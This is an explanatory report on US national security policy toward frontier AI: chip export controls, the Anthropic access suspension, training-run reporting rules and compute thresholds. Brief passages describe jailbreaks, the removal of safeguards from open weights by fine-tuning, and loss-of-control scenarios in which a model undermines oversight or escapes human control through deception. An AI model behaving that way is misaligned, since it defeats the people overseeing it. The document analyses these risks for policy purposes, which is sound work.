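# How national security concerns shape the release of frontier AI models, from chip controls to government review

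## What governments can control: chips, training, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. A few companies in the United States and China build these models, which people use to write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or plan a biological attack, and a rival state can use them to strengthen its army. Governments therefore now treat the most capable models as a matter of national security, though what they try to control has changed considerably in a few years.

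In October 2022 the main US measure concerned hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that companies would need a licence to sell China certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In June 2026 the department wrote to Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, about two models already in service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that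 a US official had confirmed the department sent one. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

Both measures used export control, a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending an item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. Controls can cover machines, chips, software and the know-how for making them. Many controlled items are dual-use, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines as having civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The bureau enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee; the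 University of Pittsburgh's guidance on the regulations adds foreign companies and governments. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, usually called a deemed export. Letting a visitor read the plans or explaining them aloud can be enough, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California. Research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

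The law treats operating a controlled item differently from learning how it works. Pittsburgh interprets it to mean that a foreign person in the United States may use a controlled machine without a licence as long as nobody passes on the technology or source code behind it. A customer who types a question into a remote model looks more like someone operating the machine than someone reading its plans. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) called the breadth of the June order unprecedented and noted that no export restriction had previously applied to access to the two models.

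### How a model is made and reaches users

A model begins as a network of simple connected units. Developers feed it very large amounts of text, images and computer code, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting strengths are numbers called the model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

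A second stage of training needs less computing power and more human labour. The developer rewards the model for good answers and can train it to refuse some requests. Engineers then combine the weights with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, to make a product.

Users can reach the finished model in two ways. With hosted access, they send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents, and the developer keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and then run or alter the model. A government can therefore intervene at four points: the chips, the training run, the weights and access to the running model.

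### Chips and the training run

Of these, chips are the easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. A large training cluster fills a data centre and uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. Only a few firms design the best chips, fabricate them or build the lithography machines that print their circuits. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these features. They are information, which people can easily share while keeping their own copy.

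A government restricts chips by requiring a licence for their sale. Chip designers, toolmakers and distributors must comply, and the 2022 rules also covered some foreign-made chips and some work by Americans at Chinese chip plants. Officials can lift the requirement whenever they choose, but they cannot easily restrict chips already installed in foreign data centres, which keep working after the rules change. Licensing is also imprecise, because the seller of a chip has little idea what a model trained on it will be able to do. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the weaknesses of chip controls: better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, buyers have reasons to smuggle chips or develop their own supply, and some small specialised models could be dangerous without needing many chips.

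Governments can also regulate the training run itself. They can require a developer to report the run, protect the computers it uses, test the resulting model, or, in principle, get permission before starting. Because computation can be measured, lawmakers can limit these duties to runs above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. The duties fall on the developer and may also fall on the cloud company that rents it the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives cloud companies four possible roles, which are protecting their customers' intellectual property, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Regulating through cloud companies is more precise than controlling chips, because a cloud company can refuse one customer or one kind of work and reverse that decision a week later.

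A developer can resume a paused training run. Once a run has finished, the weights exist and restrictions on training no longer affect that model. The size of the run is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a threshold that counts only the first stage of training would miss part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from the second stage of training and from extra computation while the model is answering, rather than from larger models alone.

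### Weights

Model weights are a computer file. A government can forbid a developer to publish them, require a licence before anyone sends them to a foreign person, or set standards for guarding them against theft. These rules apply first to the developer. After publication, they would have to apply to the websites that host copies and everyone who has downloaded one, and they would largely fail. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot force a repair on those copies either. A government can therefore lift a ban on publication at any time, but it cannot reverse its permission once a developer has published the weights.

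Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. These include refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Filters and account checks run on the developer's computers, so a person with a private copy can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the holder can undo them through fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the resulting risks as irreversible. Before release, developers can remove harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning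 than defences added after training, although the model may lose useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Universities and companies that could never afford a training run can study the model, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. More people can look for faults in the model.

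Weights that a developer keeps private can also be stolen. A thief would get the most capable models without the developer's filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. They expect some of the work needed to protect weights, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years.

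### Access to a running model

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it. The table lists them in Bengio and colleagues' order, and the entries in its last column follow from who holds the weights.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
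| Through one application | Use the model inside that application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Through a programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model as well | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, training data and code | Study how the developer trained it as well | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |

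When a developer keeps a model's weights private, a government can try to control who uses the model, for what purposes, and when. It can bar certain nationalities or countries, or press for tiered access, in which users get different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need. It can also ask to examine a model before others receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares early oversight of this kind to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses.

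The developer and any company that resells the model have to carry out the restriction. LBC, a British broadcaster, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions. A restriction by nationality is harder to apply than a complete one, because the company has to know each user's citizenship.

It also matters which users lose access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety and security, and defenders who use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A cut-off meant for attackers also blocks evaluators and defenders unless it includes an exception for them.

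Restricting access is the quickest of the four controls to impose or reverse, because the developer can turn the model off or on for every user from one place. After a shutoff, users still keep the code the model wrote for them and the software flaws it found. If they saved enough of its answers, they can also use them to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation.

Hosted access also lets a developer repair safeguards while the model is in use. Users find ways around them, known as jailbreaks, typically by wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model perfectly resistant. It says it aims to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock only a narrow range of responses or are very hard to find, and to monitor use so that it can shut down the ones that succeed. Only a company that runs the model itself can monitor use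 and shut down jailbreaks in this way.

### Three security worries

Governments invoke national security for different concerns, which call for different measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between rogue actors, rival states and AI systems that nobody controls. The paper argues for treating advanced AI much as states treat nuclear weapons, but the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts that strategy.

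The worry about criminals and terrorists is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as by hacking or making a biological weapon. A model's uplift is how much it improves a person's ability to do something, compared with the other tools that person has. Researchers measure uplift by giving some people the model and others only, say, the internet, and comparing how well they do. A model may answer every question about a pathogen correctly and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have served as well. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar comparison for whole releases, which they call marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what existing models and technologies already pose. They warn that a series of releases can greatly increase the danger even if each one adds only a small, acceptable amount.

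Few criminals could obtain enough chips to train a frontier model, so most would have to use someone else's. Safeguards, account checks and decisions about publishing weights therefore affect them most directly. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose keeping advanced chips from terrorist groups.

Chip controls aim mainly to limit a rival state's ability to train its own models. Such a state can use AI to gain power without misusing it in the ordinary sense. If a foreign army uses a model to plan its logistics better, or foreign companies use one to write software faster, the balance of power may shift, though safeguards aren't designed to block these uses. Cutting off hosted access denies a rival the use of one model but doesn't stop it from training its own. Concerns about misuse and about a rival's power overlap when a state's hackers rent a commercial model and use it to break into networks,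 as any criminal might.

The remaining worry is that a model acts outside its operator's control, which can happen without anyone intending harm and has little to do with the user's nationality. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe version, in which people have no clear way to regain control: the model can undermine oversight, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on factors such as whether the model can reach the internet, which accounts it can use, and how important the systems around it are.

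Woodward and Rogoyski object to attributing such failures to a machine with its own intentions. They argue that a system told to find a path through a network will take any route that works, including routes its operator never considered, unless the operator sets and enforces boundaries. They see much of the near-term danger as a containment problem and think regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models. A company can lose control of a model during its own tests, before any customer has access or any release rule applies.

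## 2018 to 2022: controls on chips and technical knowledge

From 2001 to 2018, US presidents used emergency powers to keep the Export Administration Regulations in force because the statute behind them had expired. The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gave the regulations a permanent basis. It was also the basis for restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) links the Act's most novel provision, Section 1758, to a parallel reform of the committee that reviews foreign purchases of US companies. Legislators worried that Chinese investors and customers could acquire a new technology before it was on a control list. Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, therefore requires the president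 to continually identify technologies of this kind that are "essential to the national security of the United States".

The Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". Officials must consider how far a technology has already developed abroad, how a control would affect US research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also invite public comment. The Commerce Department did so on 19 November 2018, as the law firm MassPoint (2018) reported, and its list of candidate fields included AI, from neural networks to speech processing. The AI entry covered most of the academic discipline. Researchers in many countries worked in that discipline, largely in public, so a broad control would have been hard to justify on any of the three considerations.

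A congressional commission on China complained in 2021 that the Commerce Department had asked for comments twice and then taken no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. In August 2022 the department imposed controls on one narrow item, software for designing the newest kind of transistor. The same year it stopped trying to distinguish emerging technologies from foundational ones and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies", according to Torres Trade Law.

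The one prominent control on AI software was very narrow. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export the software to any country except Canada. The definition, reproduced in Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020), covered only software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. The software also had to have every feature on a list, beginning with a graphical interface in which a user marks objects such as vehicles or houses as training examples. Software that did the same job from a command line was therefore not covered.

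The bureau put the software in a temporary category, where controls expire after one year unless officials renew them. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports that the bureau extended the controls to January 2022. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no direct link between the rule and the Section 1758 search.

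### Published research and the case of GPT-2

Much AI knowledge was outside the regulations. They do not apply to published information or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Journal articles, open conference talks and files on public websites all count as published. A separate exemption covers research that scientists ordinarily publish, but only if they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons.

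Unpublished technology can still be controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies* defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Suppose a chip company gives a US university its confidential design methods for a joint project, and a Chinese doctoral student works on it. The student's results may be exempt if the group is free to publish them. But the company's methods are an input to the research, so showing them to the student can be a deemed export that needs a licence. If the company insists on approving publications, the results can lose their exemption.

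These rules gave the government no role in the best-known early decision to withhold a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English. It published a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI gave outside researchers access under agreements, and they tested how credible readers found the model's text and whether extremists could adapt the model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No law required OpenAI to delay the release or prohibited it from publishing everything in February.

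The delay achieved little beyond gaining time. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of rented computing. Withholding a model could work only while few others could afford to build one like it. The US government later made the need for costly computing its main point of control, though it was worried about China's army rather than spam.

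### The rules of 7 October 2022

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the more powerful H100 to China. The requirement came in an is-informed letter, which applies only to the company that receives it. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned the restriction into a general rule.

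Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Link speed matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and a fast chip with a slow link spends part of its time waiting. The A100 reached both limits, with a link that runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992, based on 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

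To keep buyers from getting around those limits by building a supercomputer from weaker parts, the rule also required a licence for many items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. KPMG quotes the rule's definition of a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet or less. The bureau also claimed authority over chips made abroad with US software or equipment. Without that provision, the rule would have missed most of the chips it targeted, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

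The bureau added certain chip-making machines to its control list and also restricted what any supplier could send to an advanced Chinese plant. A plant counted as advanced if it made logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to service such a plant. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, but it promised to review equipment case by case for Chinese factories owned by US or allied companies.

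The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited China's surveillance of its citizens. Earlier controls had mostly depended on an exporter knowing that a buyer was building weapons. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between commercial and defence industries, made that hard to know, so the bureau controlled the item regardless of the buyer. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the wider aim, saying that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and would keep "as large of a lead as possible".

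Hardware suited that aim mainly because, as Sastry and colleagues later explained, chips are countable and come from a handful of firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most leading AI chips. The US government could regulate both because they used US technology. The bureau controlled knowledge less strictly. It exempted deemed exports from the new chip licence requirement, so US firms could keep Chinese engineers on their design teams without applying for a licence. It also chose not to issue the equipment controls under Section 1758 because the comment period would have taken too long. The most consequential technology control of the period therefore did not go through the process that Congress had created in 2018.

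### Redesigned chips

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering either figure, and it chose to lower the link speed. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with a similarly slowed link.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed from the test. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough for a chip to be restricted, so the rule covered the A800 and the H800. To stop manufacturers from selling several small chips in place of one large one, the bureau added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 faced the full restriction if its density reached 5.92, and chips somewhat below these limits fell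 into a notification or licensing tier. The bureau also extended the rule to dozens of other countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The bureau's companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), widened the list of controlled chip-making tools.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the lower tier's threshold for a chip of its density. It was slow for training, but its fast link and ample memory made it good at running trained models. The Commerce Department stopped sales with another is-informed letter in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

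| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China under the 2022 limits | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

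DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which had been legal to sell to China for a year, and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. Because the H800 had the full processing power of the H100, this result is better evidence that the export limit was badly drawn than that chips don't matter. DeepSeek's founder also said in an interview that year that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Critics of the controls nevertheless took the result as proof that clever engineering could defeat them.

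### Smuggling and rented computers

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Prosecutions confirm that smuggling occurs but don't establish its total scale. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

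Diversion can also happen at the factory. In 2024 analysts found circuits made by TSMC inside a processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei had apparently obtained them through another firm's order. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required chip factories to vet new customers and report on the risky ones.

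Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access over the internet. An export licence covers the shipment of a chip, and a company that rents chips located in Malaysia or the United States receives no shipment. In 2024, Reuters found from public tender documents that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. The following year, the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. The data centre's owner could have cut such customers off, but it had little reason to do so under the export rules.

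In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close such routes with the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world and also covered some model weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the Commerce Department admitted a year later that the abrupt suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

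### Selling to China again

Opponents also argued that the controls would lead China to learn to do without American chips. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that strict rules had shifted market share to Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American hardware. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100, in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

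The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It moved exports to China of chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. The chips therefore had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected its 25 percent as an import tariff.

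Democrats in Congress objected that the policy contradicted the 2018 Act. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* quotes the Act's commitment to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's "military potential". Some Republicans were also uneasy. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the same Act to publish the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

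China received far fewer chips than the US approved because the Chinese government restricted imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August and said that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

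This counts against Sacks's theory. Beijing was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, even while its own companies were short of computing power, so the US did not gain leverage just by being willing to sell. FDD is more critical, concluding that H200 sales relieve the shortage and give China time to finish its own chips. Beijing's refusals also limited that relief, and they do not show how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency the controls caused.

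Congress then moved to take some of the decision away from the president. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make businesses track their chips, and press allies to restrict more chip-making equipment, though in a softer form than the measure's sponsors first proposed. The ban resembles the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress), which its sponsors drafted as a new section 1758A of the 2018 law, directly after the mandate on emerging technologies.

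The House had not yet voted when the text came out. Another provision would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. A Chinese company renting a chip abroad would then face a control much like the one on buying it.

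## 2023 and 2024: reporting duties for the largest training runs

The October 2022 chip controls applied regardless of what a buyer planned to train. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Officials began to ask what a model could help its users do. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI itself was calling for powerful models to be licensed in 2023.

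Biological weapons and hacking became the leading examples of how AI models might threaten national security. In a classroom exercise at MIT in June 2023, students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the chatbots helped the students more than a search engine would have. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years models might supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack.

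Early experiments found that the models of the time gave would-be attackers little extra help. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported on teams that had planned a mock biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students the same month and measured a slight gain in accuracy from GPT-4, too small to rule out chance. OpenAI's own testers had earlier found GPT-4 useful for drafting phishing emails but no better than existing tools at breaking into networks.

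Amodei's forecast was about later models, so none of this contradicted it. But it left the US government worrying about systems that only their developers could examine. In July 2023, seven companies had promised the White House to have outsiders test their models before release, but no law required them to tell the government what the testers found.

### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, applies the old export-control term "dual-use" to AI models. It defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), and works across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

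The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets; and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block these uses, which is sensible because a thief could easily remove the safeguards.

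Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to tell the Commerce Department about three things:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training run against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and what the company did about the results.

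Until official guidance on testing existed, the third report had to cover any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order required companies to report to the government, but not to get permission before releasing a model. A company whose model did alarmingly well on a biological weapons test had to share the result but could release the model the next day, and the Commerce Department had no power under the order to delay it. The reporting clause itself also did not require companies to run tests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress critique of the measures taken in 2026, says Biden's order imposed only two principal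 kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, both small compared with the 2026 measures.

Because a definition based on what a model can do is hard to apply before the model exists, the order set numerical thresholds for the reports until the Commerce Department could write better ones. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would change only the threshold for clusters.

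| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same, through a separate survey |
| Owning or acquiring a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, in any number of data centres |

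The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because models that learn from DNA or protein sequences are specialised and much smaller. Developers reached it sooner. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations.

The bureau had begun with a one-off mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Under the proposed rule, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned to pass a threshold within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

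### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

The order also addressed a gap in the chip controls, which did not stop foreign developers from renting American computers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024) proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose a better test, the order presumed that a model could help with cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size in the table.

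Most of this scheme predated concern about chatbots. President Trump ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks and moving on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's order extended the checks to resellers and added the training reports. Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The proposal also let the Commerce Secretary restrict or bar accounts for any country or person with a record of such abuse.

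Cloud companies and others had commented on an early outline in 2021. Most expected substantial costs. Some doubted that the identity checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to avoid them, and some expected foreign customers to move to non-American providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that at least some companies would face costs and offered an exemption to any that could show they already followed good practice against abuse. It had no real answer to the concern about evasion. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compares the checks to those in other industries, where they help companies spot fraud and terrorist financing.

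A foreign developer could also avoid the training reports by dividing its work among several providers so that none of them saw a run above the threshold. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### What 10^26 operations means

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, from two numbers. One is the number of parameters. The other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads in training. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

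training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) that trains on about 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations. The proposed rule counted a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations. Without that note, a company could have counted each pair as one and halved its total.

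The same formula gives estimates for real models from their developers' published figures. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
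| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Model exactly at the threshold | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 10^26 | 100% |

An outsider can check the estimate against the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations, though it would take longer in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for such a run would cost around $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

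### Why computing power is an imperfect measure of danger

The case for a compute threshold depends on three links. More computation tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting its training data, a pattern called a scaling law. Fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that every link is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A steady fall in errors can produce a sudden jump in a particular skill, and some skills have got worse with scale before recovering. The risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well hospitals, software companies and others can defend themselves.

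A model's ability can be only loosely linked to the computation used to train it. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best open-weight models in the world when it was released in December 2024, but its training used about a thirtieth of the computation that would have triggered a report. Better algorithms and a design that activates only a small fraction of the model's parameters at a time had greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

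Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar work after the main run can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the original amount. They would still leave fine-tuning out of the count, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure and report repeatedly. The proposed rule defined training to include fine-tuning but left unclear whether a company had to add that computation to the original run's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation is another way around a threshold, since a developer can get comparable abilities from an existing model with much less computation.

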